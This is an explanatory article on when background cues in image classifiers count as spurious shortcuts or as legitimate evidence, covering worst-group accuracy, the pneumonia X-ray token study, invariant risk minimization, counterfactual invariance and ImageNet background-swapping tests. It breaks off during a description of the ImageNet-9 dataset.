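# Spurious and causal features in image classifiers: when the background is evidence and when it is a shortcut

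## What researchers mean when they call a background cue spurious

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "bittern" or "tractor". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from examples. Nearly every photograph shows more than the thing its label names. A bittern, a brown heron that lives in reedbeds, usually has reeds around it, and a network can use the reeds to predict "bittern". Many researchers call such a cue spurious and try to train networks that ignore it. Others count at least some background cues as sound evidence, like the evidence a birdwatcher uses when the bird is half hidden. Part of the disagreement is about the word "spurious", which has one settled meaning in statistics and several looser ones in machine learning.

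The *foreground* is the pixels of the object that the label names. The *background*, or context, is everything else in the image, including other objects. A *feature*, or cue, is any pattern in the image that a classifier can use to predict the label, and a *core feature* is one that belongs to the object itself, such as a beak or fur. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data, but somebody judges it the wrong basis for the prediction, and that judgement is the main reason the term is hard to define.

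### How a network comes to use the background

Training starts from a large set of photographs that people have labelled. The network turns the pixels of each photograph into one score per label, by way of millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function ℓ measures how far the scores lie from the correct answer, and an algorithm shifts the parameters a little at a time in whatever direction lowers the loss. For n photographs x with labels y and a network f, the quantity it minimises is the average

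(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way to train a classifier. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that ERM takes no account of the spurious attribute. It takes no account of the object either, because the network receives only images and labels, with no description of what makes a bird a bittern.

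Suppose a training set holds 100 photographs of bitterns, which are brown and live among reeds, and 100 of woodcocks, which are also brown but live in woods. Reeds surround 95 of the bitterns and trees surround 95 of the woodcocks, while the remaining five of each species are in the other bird's habitat. The rule "reeds mean bittern, trees mean woodcock" is right for 190 of the 200 photographs, or 95%, even though it ignores the bird. It is wrong for all five bitterns among trees and all five woodcocks among reeds. Researchers measure this weakness with *worst-group accuracy*. They sort the photographs by label and background, compute the accuracy in each group and report the lowest, which is 0% in this example.

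A network could learn the plumage and get all 200 photographs right. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why it often doesn't. The background may be easier to learn, or the core features may be noisier, as they would be if both birds were well camouflaged. A very large network can also use the reeds for most of the photographs and memorise the ten exceptions.

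The amount of information in a background varies widely between datasets. In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026), networks for agricultural photographs classified patches that showed mostly background. On the OpenSprayer dataset, their accuracy averaged 70.2%, compared with 93.4% on whole images. On PlantVillage and Sugarcane, their accuracy on the patches was 12.9% and 16.9%, where guessing would give 6.7% and 9.1%. Some patches may still contain some leaf, so these figures may slightly overestimate how well the networks can classify from the background alone.

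Ordinary testing does not reveal that a classifier relies on the background, because developers usually split their photographs at random into a training set and a test set, and reeds stand behind the bitterns in both. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a toy case in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched the label. At least three rules fitted the training data: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data favored shape,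 the rule that the people who set the task intended.

Geirhos and colleagues define a *shortcut* as a rule that succeeds on i.i.d. test data and fails on data that differ in some systematic way. A network's design affects which shortcuts it can use. For example, a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, could not have used position in the star-and-moon task. Collecting more data helps less than one might hope. If every photographer goes to the reedbed, a million photographs contain the same correlation as a hundred. Geirhos and colleagues found that shortcuts were still plentiful in very large datasets, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also argues that scaling does not easily solve the problem.

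*Distribution shift* is the general name for a difference between the training data and the data a classifier is used on. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) distinguishes two forms. A subpopulation shift changes how often each label occurs, as when bitterns become three times as common. A mechanism shift changes which images go with a label, as when bitterns start to appear beside car parks. A rule that identifies bitterns by the reeds around them is much more likely to fail under a mechanism shift.

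People also use surroundings to recognise objects. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Palmer showed 64 students a line drawing of a scene and then, briefly, a drawing of a single object to identify. According to a teaching sheet on the experiment (ShortCutsTV, 2017), the students identified 83% of objects correctly after a scene that fitted, such as a kitchen before a loaf of bread, 63% with no scene, and 49% after a scene that did not fit. They identified only 40% when the object did not fit the scene but looked like something that would, such as a mailbox shaped like a loaf. The review *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* describes a stronger benefit, in which people readily recognise objects in context that they could not recognise at all in isolation. People and networks therefore both use context. The difference, according to Geirhos and colleagues, is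 that missing context disturbs people much less.

### From "not causal" to four working standards

In statistics, a correlation between two quantities is spurious when neither causes the other. It may arise by chance or because a third quantity affects both. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the moon, whose phase governs both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. The two therefore rise and fall together, although changing the tides would not change the brightness. This correlation is spurious by definition, but it is steady enough that a model could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness of the night.

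Cutting down the reeds behind a bittern would not change the bird's species, so the correlation between reeds and bitterns is not causal, though it may hold year after year. Under the statistical definition, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, which makes almost every background cue spurious, including the reliable ones. The definition is therefore of little use for deciding which cues a classifier should use. It is also hard to apply, because the usual test of a cause is to change one thing and see whether another changes, and nobody can intervene on a training set, which is a fixed record.

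Some papers simply assume that the background is spurious. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) assumes that the foreground causally determines the label while the background determines some other attribute. Ye and colleagues list background among the "non-essential" features of an image and define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a spurious correlation can be perfect, with a coefficient of one, so the strength of a correlation cannot determine whether it is spurious. Under their definition, somebody decides which features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and a correlation between any other feature and the label is spurious.

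Steinmann and colleagues also sort these correlations by origin. Some are *world-induced*, such as the one between water birds and water, where the birds spend more of their time. Others are *sampling-induced*, as when a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the pictures of one class. Both kinds allow shortcuts, and both count as spurious if the task is to judge the bird by its own characteristics. The difference still matters greatly to anyone who wants to use the classifier, because a world-induced correlation may also hold where the classifier is deployed.

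Bell and Wang studied which standards machine-learning researchers use in practice to call a correlation spurious. They searched Semantic Scholar for open-access papers that had at least one citation and matched "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" or "shortcut", and found 713. They sampled 200 of these at random and kept 49, discarding low-quality preprints and papers on unrelated topics such as "shortcut connections", a component of network design. They added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies. Each of them coded the resulting 65 papers independently, and they then compared their readings and refined a shared codebook. They later added 222 papers, for a total of 287. They assigned each paper one or more standards or noted that it offered no definition.

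| Standard | A model should use only correlations that… | Share of the 287 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | hold in data the model has not seen | 44% |
| Relevance | bear on the task | 36% |
| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm | 28% |
| Human-likeness | a person doing the same task would use | 18% |
| Causal definition | reflect cause and effect | 4% (12 papers) |

The last row of the published table reads "Casual", which must be a misprint for "causal", since Bell and Wang write that very few papers relied on causal theory or formal causal definitions. The shares add up to more than 100% because one paper can appeal to several standards. The sample also includes research on language, so the percentages are only a rough guide to work on image backgrounds. Even so, the statistical meaning is clearly a minority usage among the researchers who use the word most.

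### A metal token in chest X-rays

Bell and Wang introduce their standards with a medical case. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of Indiana hospitals. Pneumonia was the label on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Someone who knew which hospital an X-ray came from therefore knew a lot about the likely diagnosis.

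The study scored its networks by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On pooled images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, a rule that ranked images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals' images reached 0.931 on new images from the same pool. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, because identifying the hospital doesn't help rank images that all come from it. On images from Indiana, it scored 0.815.

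In a separate part of the study, Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heatmaps, which mark the regions that contribute most to a network's output, highlighted the small metal token that technicians place at the corner of the image to indicate left or right. The token is part of the background because it lies outside the lungs.

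Later papers tend to simplify this. Ye and colleagues and Bell and Wang both describe the pneumonia network itself as relying on the token, but the heatmaps cannot establish that. The token was also not necessary for identifying NIH images. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of these were each enough on their own to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

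Zech and colleagues found better evidence that the pneumonia networks used the hospital as a cue by building their own training sets. Each set had 20,000 patients and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the two hospitals varied. When the hospitals had equal rates, a network scored 0.739 on the pooled test images and 0.732 on the Indiana images. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, but the same pattern appeared when the NIH had the higher rate.

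A pneumonia detector that did use the token would fail all four standards. The token has no bearing on whether lungs are infected, and its link with the disease does not hold at a hospital that uses tokens differently. No radiologist would diagnose from it, and a model that did might send a sick patient home. The token is also spurious under the causal definition, because moving it does not change whether the patient has pneumonia. The underlying problem has persisted since the networks of 2018. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports MIT research in which the model with the best average performance could be the worst model for 6 to 75% of the data from a new setting.

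Even in a hospital, a cue can be spurious by one standard and not by another. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so tubes are common in X-rays with that label, and a network may learn to detect the tube. Zech and colleagues note that such a cue may generalize well between hospitals because it reflects common medical practice. But a network that relies on the tube would still miss the emergency patient who has not had one yet, and who most needs the diagnosis.

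### A marsh behind a marsh bird

Researchers do not agree about the bittern's reeds as they do about the token. Under the relevance standard, whether the reeds are spurious depends on the task. If the label is about the bird's body, the reeds are irrelevant, which is the assumption behind Waterbirds, a widely used test set of birds on artificial backgrounds. Steinmann and colleagues observe that the task could equally be to classify images by habitat, and then the background would be relevant and the bird's own features spurious. Someone who just wants to know which species is in the photograph would presumably accept either the bird's features or the background as evidence.

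Bell and Wang object that papers appeal to relevance without defining it, and that the judgment depends on how the researcher reads the task, not on the data. They discuss a photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection whose standard version has 1,000 labels. The photograph shows a person posing with a caught fish and is labelled "tench", a kind of fish. Only the fish counts as relevant because the list of labels includes "tench" but not "angler". By the same reasoning, researchers call flowers spurious in pictures of insects. With a different list of labels, the background can become relevant. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, show a photograph in which the owners in the background are critical to identifying which dog it is.

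By the standard of human-likeness, the reeds seem to be a legitimate cue, given Palmer's loaf and the birdwatcher's habits. Bell and Wang reply that this standard assumes a complete and universal account of human vision, which nobody has. Most psychological research uses participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and some central findings on visual perception differ substantially in other societies.

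Research on scene context supports them. Davenport (2005), in *Context in Object and Scene Perception*, showed people colour photographs for 80 milliseconds. They named 82% of objects correctly on a fitting background and 68% on an unfitting one, which agrees with Palmer. But they named 91% when there was no background, whereas Palmer's students did worse without a scene. Davenport suggests that an isolated object benefits from its clear outline. Hollingworth and Henderson found no benefit from a fitting scene once they had controlled for biased guessing, though Davenport argues that their design favoured the unfitting objects. *Scene Context Impairs Perception of Semantically Congruent Objects* reports two experiments, with 300 participants in all, in which a fitting scene made perception worse. Context may still help people, but what a person would use changes with the task and the exposure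 time, so it is a weak basis for deciding what a network should use. It is also strange to require a network to resemble people when the aim, as often, is to outperform them.

How harmful a mistake is depends on who uses the answer. In a hobbyist's phone app, wrongly reporting a bittern does almost no harm. In a survey that decides whether a wetland gets protection, a network that reports bitterns wherever it detects reeds could do real damage. Bell and Wang object that the standard requires deciding first which harms count. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, and networks that classify hair colour tend to use gender as a cue. Researchers call this spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute, although a mistake about hair colour is unlikely to hurt anyone much. By contrast, a stable correlation can cause harm in software that detects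 abusive text. Mentions of minority groups do correlate with online abuse, but a model that uses this correlation will penalise innocent mentions of those groups.

The last standard, generalizability, is the one researchers invoke most often. Reeds as a cue for bitterns generalize very well to next spring's photographs from the same marsh, and probably to other marshes, but not to photographs of a bittern in a zoo or a migrant in a garden. Bell and Wang complain above all that papers demand generalization and rarely say to what. Every correlation fails under some possible distribution of images, so requiring a cue to generalize to every distribution would make every correlation spurious, including the one between a bittern and its beak.

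In practice, researchers want correlations to generalize in particular ways, which they describe loosely with phrases such as "natural distribution shifts" or "real-world scenarios". These phrases don't specify which test images to use. A correlation that holds in photographs from another city may fail in photographs from another continent, though both are natural shifts. Reeds could be a reliable cue for bitterns in a network that serves the wardens of a single wetland, but not in one that sorts pictures from zoos and roadsides.

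## Cows on grass and camels in the desert: correlated features and causal features

The most familiar example of a background shortcut is a network that tells cows from camels by the ground under them. It trains on photographs of cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, learns the rule "green means cow, beige means camel", and fails on a cow at the beach. Neither of the two papers that researchers usually cite for this example reports training such a network, though they repeat the story so often that it reads like an experimental result.

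### Three photographs and a thought experiment

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, printed three photographs of cows with the tags assigned by ClarifAI, a commercial service. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the five most confident tags included "cow" (0.99). For a cow at the beach, they were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The tags for the third photograph, also from a beach, included "mammal" but not "cow". Three photographs cannot show that the sand was responsible, since the animals may also have differed in size, pose or lighting. The paper uses them only to illustrate a weakness it describes as known "anecdotally". Its measurements come from camera-trap photographs of wild animals, and it does not compare cows with camels.

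A year later, in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) added the camel and called the case "a thought experiment". Retellings tend to omit this detail. Bell and Wang, for instance, credit Beery and colleagues, via Arjovsky and colleagues, with a model that learned to tell the two animals apart.

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a real test. It used an image generator to produce photorealistic images of four dog breeds in six kinds of scenery. In the easiest version of the task, 97% of the bulldogs in one training set and 87% in another were in a desert, and each of the other breeds had its own usual scenery. In the test images, every breed appeared in the usual scenery of another. A network that followed only the background would have got almost all of them wrong, and one that ignored it would have been unaffected. A standard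 network pretrained on ImageNet scored 72% on this version and 66% on the hardest. Its mistakes gave further signs that it relied on the scenery. So the failure in the story is real but partial, because the network also used the dogs themselves.

### The arrows behind a photograph

A causal diagram has a point for each quantity and an arrow from each cause to its effects. In a diagram for a photo of a cow, one arrow runs from the animal's kind to its appearance, because being a cow gives it hooves and a certain outline. Two more arrows run to the pixels, one from the animal's appearance and one from the scenery, because the camera records both.

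The kind of animal in a photograph and the scenery around it are also correlated. One reason is that they share a cause, since a dry climate both produces sand and leads people to keep camels. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call this confounding. Another reason is selection. Photographers prefer a cow in a meadow to a cow in a milking shed, so cows appear in meadows more often in photographs than in life.

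We can use the diagram to predict what an intervention would do. If we move a cow from grass to a beach, the background changes, but the animal is still a cow with the same outline. This kind of intervention breaks the link between cows and grass but not the link between cows and their outline.

In this literature, a *causal feature* is one whose relation to the label stays the same under interventions on the rest of the scene. A cow's outline qualifies, even though it is an effect of the animal's kind. No pixel causes the animal to be a cow, and painting over the legs or the grass in a photograph doesn't change the animal. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore assume that causes operate among the things in front of the camera, and they treat stable correlations in images as a proxy for those causes.

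Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, complain that researchers now use "spurious" for any feature that correlates with the label without causing it. They say the correlation is not spurious if the label causes the feature, and they avoid the word. Their point complicates the case of the bittern and its reeds. A bittern goes to the reeds because it is a bittern, and a woodcock released in the same marsh would presumably leave for the woods. A wild animal's species may well cause its background, in which case the habitat is not clearly spurious even under the strict statistical definition. This applies less to cows, because farmers mostly decide where cows are kept.

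### Predicting a cause from its effect

The direction of the causal arrows also affects which probabilities one should expect to stay the same. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, distinguish causal learning, which predicts an effect from its cause, from anticausal learning, which predicts a cause from its effect. They give handwritten digit recognition as an example of anticausal learning, because the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the hand movement that produces the image. Recognising a cow from its photograph is anticausal in the same way.

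Write Y for the animal's kind and X for the image. Cows look the way they do whether they make up half of all photographs or a tenth, so P(X | Y), the probability of an image given the kind, should not depend on how common cows are. A classifier needs P(Y | X), the probability of the kind given the image, and this does depend on it, by Bayes' rule:

P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) × P(Y) / P(X).

Suppose the animal's outline looks cow-like in 80% of cow photographs and 20% of camel photographs. If half the photographs show cows, a photograph with a cow-like outline has an 80% probability of showing a cow. If only a tenth do, the probability falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. So even a causal feature's relation to the label changes when the mix of animals changes.

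Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which a fictional student takes the opposite view of image classification. The label, he argues, is a word that a person typed after looking at the pixels, so the pixels cause the label and the problem is causal. If annotators agree with one another, the step from pixels to word is the same everywhere, and standard training has a good chance of succeeding. The two views concern different labels. One is the kind of animal, which is what someone counting camels cares about, and the other is the word somebody typed. If the label is the typed word, the background can be one of its causes, since an annotator may type "camel" for a distant brown shape because of the dunes around it.

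*Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues, 2016) uses the same vocabulary in almost the opposite way. There, a causal feature is one that causes the object to be present. Asphalt is a causal feature for cars, because without a road there would usually be no car. Wheels and the car's shadow are anticausal, because they are there as a result of the car. In this usage a background can be causal, while the core features mostly are not.

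They wanted to know whether ordinary photographs contain a statistical trace of these directions. First they trained a small network on artificial scatterplots with known causes. On one hundred real cause-and-effect pairs, it got the direction right 79% of the time. They then took 512 features from an image network and, using 99,309 photographs, applied the small network to each feature paired with each of twenty kinds of object. For each kind of object they kept the 1% of features that looked most causal and the 1% that looked most anticausal, about five of each. Finally they blacked out either the object or everything around it to find out which features depended on the object and which on its surroundings.

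In all twenty categories, the anticausal features depended more on the object than the causal features did. With the top 20% of features instead of the top 1%, this held for 16 categories. Lopez-Paz and colleagues put the probability of the main result arising by chance at about one in a million, but this treats the categories as independent although they share the same 512 features. They found no consistent pattern for context and had not expected one, because context can precede the object, as a road precedes a car, or follow from it, as a shadow does. The result is decent evidence that the parts of an object tend to register as its effects, but it gives no way to sort background cues into safe and unsafe ones. They also point out that blacking out a car in an image is not an intervention on the scene.

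### Invariant risk minimization

Causal features still predict the label after an intervention, but nobody can intervene on a finished dataset. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed using the differences that already exist between sources of photographs, such as countries, years and cameras. Each source is an *environment*. In their example, green pasture is behind 80% of the cows in one country and 90% in another, while cows have the same shape in both. The difference in percentages shows that the link between grass and cows is unstable. Researchers normally shuffle all their sources together before training, which destroys this information.

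Invariant risk minimization (IRM) turns the idea into an objective. It looks for a Φ and a w that

minimise Σ R^e(w∘Φ), summed over every e in E_tr,

subject to w ∈ argmin_w̄ R^e(w̄∘Φ) for every e in E_tr.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- e is one environment, and E_tr is the set of training environments.
- Φ is the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers, its representation.
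- w is the classifier that turns those numbers into a prediction, and w∘Φ means applying Φ first and then w.
- R^e is the risk in environment e, which is the average loss over its photographs.
- w̄ stands for any possible classifier on top of Φ, and argmin picks out those with the lowest risk.

The top line is standard training on all the environments together. The condition below it also requires the same w to be the best possible classifier in each environment alone.

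Suppose that cows and camels are equally common, and that sand lies behind the camels as often as grass lies behind the cows. A green scene then contains a cow with probability 80% in one country and 90% in the other. If Φ keeps only the colour of the ground, the best w predicts "cow" on grass with these probabilities, so no single w is best in both countries. If Φ keeps only the shape of the animal, the same w is best everywhere. A Φ that discards the whole image also meets the condition, but its risk is high, so the top line rules it out.

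Solving this exactly is hard, because every candidate Φ requires a search for the best w in every environment. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the condition with a penalty:

minimise Σ [ R^e(Φ) + λ × ‖∇_w R^e(w·Φ)‖² ], with w fixed at 1.

Here Φ produces the prediction and w is a single number that multiplies it. The gradient ∇_w measures how fast the risk would change if w scaled all the predictions up or down slightly, and it is zero when the scale is already right. λ sets the weight of the penalty. A network that predicts "cow" with 85% confidence for every green scene is overconfident in the 80% country and underconfident in the 90% country. The gradient is therefore non-zero in both, and the penalty adds to the network's loss.

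Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, a task that uses handwritten digits with artificial colours. They labelled each digit low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), then flipped a random 25% of the labels. They coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. Standard training scored 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% on the test, while IRMv1 scored 70.8% and 66.9%. A network trained on grey digits scored 73.0% on the test, and the flipped labels limit any rule based on shape to an expected 75%. IRMv1 therefore came close to ignoring colour, although nothing in its training specified which feature to ignore.

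### What the method needs, and where it fails

*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a spurious feature can also look invariant if the environments do not vary the right nuisance factors. If pasture lay behind 90% of the cows in both countries, the grass would look invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues explicitly assume that the environments are diverse, as does *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text. Environments usually contain different inputs, and *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) explains that a statistical test can mistake this for a change in the relation between input and label. The test it adopts still rejected a truly invariant set of variables in 6.0% to 8.7% of trials.

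It also matters which part of the system varies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) examines which predictors of Y have the same risk in every environment when X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂, and each step has random noise. This equal-risk criterion is related to IRM's. If only the noise in X₂ varies, the predictor that meets the criterion uses the cause, X₁. If only the noise in Y varies, it uses the effect, X₂. If both vary, no predictor meets the criterion. Requiring equal risk across environments therefore selects the causes of Y only when the environments differ in particular ways.

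A second group of objections is about how many environments IRM requires. Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others, the environmental features, have a relation that varies. In the linear case, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more training environments than dimensions of environmental features. With fewer, its solution relies on features whose relation to the label varies. The scenery behind a cow has many dimensions (light, fences, trees, the colour of the ground), so two countries are far too few environments. The result is worse in the nonlinear case, where a network can nearly match the ideal predictor on the training environments but, on sufficiently different data, behave like a network trained in the standard way and get almost every answer wrong if the correlations reverse.

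Arjovsky and colleagues had already conceded part of this. Their guarantee needs a number of environments that grows with the size of the representation, and, as *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) also explains, it covers only the case where Φ and w are both linear. In their experiments, two environments were often enough, perhaps because in many problems only the causal features can match across even two environments. The counterexamples do not refute this conjecture about which problems occur in practice, but it needs checking before it is relied on for a new dataset.

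IRMv1 can also go wrong where IRM would not. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced Colored MNIST to two bits of input, one for shape and one for colour. In one case, the shape bit was wrong 10% of the time in every environment, while the colour bit was wrong 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments and 90% of the time in the test. The test loss was 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for standard training and 0.38 for the linear form of IRM that IRMv1 approximates. All three predictors still followed the shape when the two bits disagreed, so they differed in confidence but not in accuracy. The fault seems to lie with the approximation, which is the version people use, rather than with the principle of IRM.

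Tasks that a network can solve perfectly pose a further problem. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) includes a problem called "cows versus camels", which uses lists of numbers instead of photographs. The animal alone determines the label, but the numbers for the animal are a hundred times smaller than those for the background, so a predictor needs very large weights to reach zero error from the animal alone. A penalty based on training error may then fail to rule out a solution that uses the background, because once the loss is close to zero in every environment, so is its gradient, whichever cues the network used. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a repair by Ahuja and colleagues for cases in which the invariant features contain all the information about the label, as they do when the cow or camel is in plain view. The repair adds an information bottleneck, a constraint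 that limits how much information the representation keeps.

IRM has had modest results on more realistic tasks. On the dog photographs, the shift from 97% to 87% should have given IRM exactly the signal it needs, but Lynch and colleagues found that it scored roughly one to two points below standard training on each of the three tasks that pair one breed with one background. CORAL, a method that makes the averages and spreads of the features similar across environments, scored 4 to 12 points above standard training. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* reports little gain from IRM in a case study on language. The definition of an invariant predictor seems to have lasted better than the method, because it clearly describes what one would want from a stable cue, while IRMv1 does not dependably achieve it.

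### The same cow in a different place

IRM needs several environments. Veitch and colleagues need only one, provided that each example comes with a record of the thing that should not matter. Call that thing Z; for the cow it is the scenery. Let X(z) be the photograph that would have resulted if the scenery had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

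f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all sceneries z and z′.

The same cow, in other words, gets the same answer on grass and on sand.

Most cows appear in only one photograph, so nobody can check this directly. Veitch and colleagues derived conditions that can be tested on ordinary data, and which one applies depends on the causal diagram. In the anticausal case, where the label causes the input, the scores must have the same distribution on grass as on sand among photographs of cows and, separately, among photographs of camels. If the input causes the label and confounding links the label to the background, the scores must have the same distribution on grass as on sand over all photographs.

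The second condition would be a mistake for cows and camels. If 95% of the grassy photographs show cows, a perfect classifier labels 95% of them "cow", but few of the sandy ones. Penalizing that difference would push the network towards wrong answers. Similarly, in the paper's experiments on text, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to irrelevant changes of wording in product reviews with an anticausal structure. The matching penalties kept accuracy steadier when the correlation changed, but slightly lowered accuracy on data like the training set. Even the right condition does not guarantee invariance, because a classifier can satisfy it on average and still change its prediction for an individual cow when the background changes.

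Full invariance also excludes some useful features. The lowered head of a grazing cow, for example, depends on both the kind of animal and the scenery. Veitch and colleagues prove that a counterfactually invariant classifier must ignore such features even when they would be useful in every setting under consideration. They leave the analyst, who knows what the classifier is for, to judge which dependencies are spurious.

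### When the background is the better cue

A small calculation shows what a classifier gains or loses by ignoring the background. Suppose two classes are equally common, and an object cue, such as the outline, indicates the right class in 80% of photographs, while a background cue does so in 95%. Suppose also that the two cues are independent given the class, so an error in one does not change the probability of an error in the other. Kamath and colleagues use the same model for their two bits. The table gives the share of photographs in each situation, first for this object cue and then for one that is right 99% of the time.

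| Object cue | Background cue | Share if the object cue is 80% reliable | Share if it is 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 76% | 94.05% |
| right | wrong | 4% | 4.95% |
| wrong | right | 19% | 0.95% |
| wrong | wrong | 1% | 0.05% |

With the 80% cue, both the background and the object are right in 76% of all photographs, only the background is right in 19%, and only the object is right in 4%. When the two disagree, the odds favor the background by 4.75 to 1, so the best classifier always follows it. The object's outline affects how confident the classifier should be but not which label it picks, so its accuracy is 76 + 19 = 95%, the same as if it used the background alone.

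Suppose the background indicates the correct label in only a share q of the photographs on which the classifier is used. A classifier that still follows the background then has accuracy q. A rule that looks only at the object is 80% accurate everywhere, so it is better once q falls below 80%. If q drops from 95% to 90%, the background is less reliable but still the better cue. If q is 10%, as in the test of the coloured digits, a classifier that follows the background is right only 10% of the time, compared with 80% for the object rule.

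Worst-group accuracy does not depend on q. It is 0% for the classifier that follows the background and 80% for the rule that uses only the object. The object rule therefore scores higher on this measure even in a place where q is still 95% and it makes four times as many mistakes as the background classifier.

When the object cue is right 99% of the time and the two cues conflict, the odds favour the object by about 5.2 to 1. The background then never changes the answer of the best classifier, which scores 99% for any q. A cow in plain view is presumably a case of this sort. If a network still labels it a camel because of the sand, the error comes from how the network learned, since the evidence in the photograph favoured a cow. The coloured digits are closer to the 80% case. Their shape was right 75% of the time and their colour 85% on average, so the best classifier for the training data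 would use the colour. Real cues will not be perfectly independent (long grass hides legs), so the exact thresholds would shift.

Repainting the background would not have changed the animal in any of these cases, so the background was never causal. Whether it helped depended on q and on the quality of the object cue, neither of which appears in a causal diagram. Being non-causal is therefore different from being unreliable in use. Core features can become unreliable too, as the outline of a cow does at dusk. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) treats the use of spurious correlations as something for a model to learn case by case. If a cue is not causal, there is reason to suspect that q will change from place to place, and the way to find out is to measure q in photographs from the place of use.

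## Swapping the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs

Ordinary testing does not show whether a network used the object or its surroundings, so researchers edit the photograph to separate the two. They can black out the object or its surroundings, or paste the object into another scene. Much of this work uses ImageNet because many classifiers train on it.

### Networks that never saw the object

Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, edited both the training and the test photographs. Many ImageNet photographs come with bounding boxes, rectangles that people drew around the labelled object. Zhu and colleagues kept only the inside of the boxes for one training set and blacked it out for another. They trained a separate copy of AlexNet, an early deep network, on each set.

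The copy that trained on backgrounds chose the right label out of 1,000 for 14.4% of test backgrounds, where guessing would give 0.1%. The copy that trained on objects was right for 60.8% of test objects. The researchers then merged the labels into 127 broader ones to compare the networks with volunteers, who looked at 256 images. The volunteers scored higher on objects alone, with 81.3% against 75.3% for the object-trained network. They were right for only 18.4% of backgrounds, compared with 41.7% for the background-trained network. That network had trained on 289,031 backgrounds, so it may have learned how people photograph each kind of object for ImageNet, which the volunteers had little chance to do.

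A network can therefore learn a lot from backgrounds, but this does not show that an ordinary network relies on them. An AlexNet trained on whole photographs scored only 3.8% when the objects were blacked out, although the black rectangles were new to it and probably lowered the score. The background also added little when the object was visible. When Zhu and colleagues combined an object network's scores with the background network's, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 62.5%.

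### How ImageNet-9 works

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test images that most later studies use. Its dataset, ImageNet-9, groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. The classes are broad because too few photographs had bounding boxes to fill narrower ones.

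A box around an object includes some background in its corners, so the researchers made most of the altered versions of the photographs with GrabCut, an algorithm that looks for the object's actual outline. They also checked the test images by hand and removed bad cut-outs.

| Version | Object | Background | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged | ordinary accuracy |
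| Only-BG-B | black box | unchanged | background, plus the size of the box |
| Only-BG-T | box covered with copies of a strip of background | unchanged | background, with less trace of the box |
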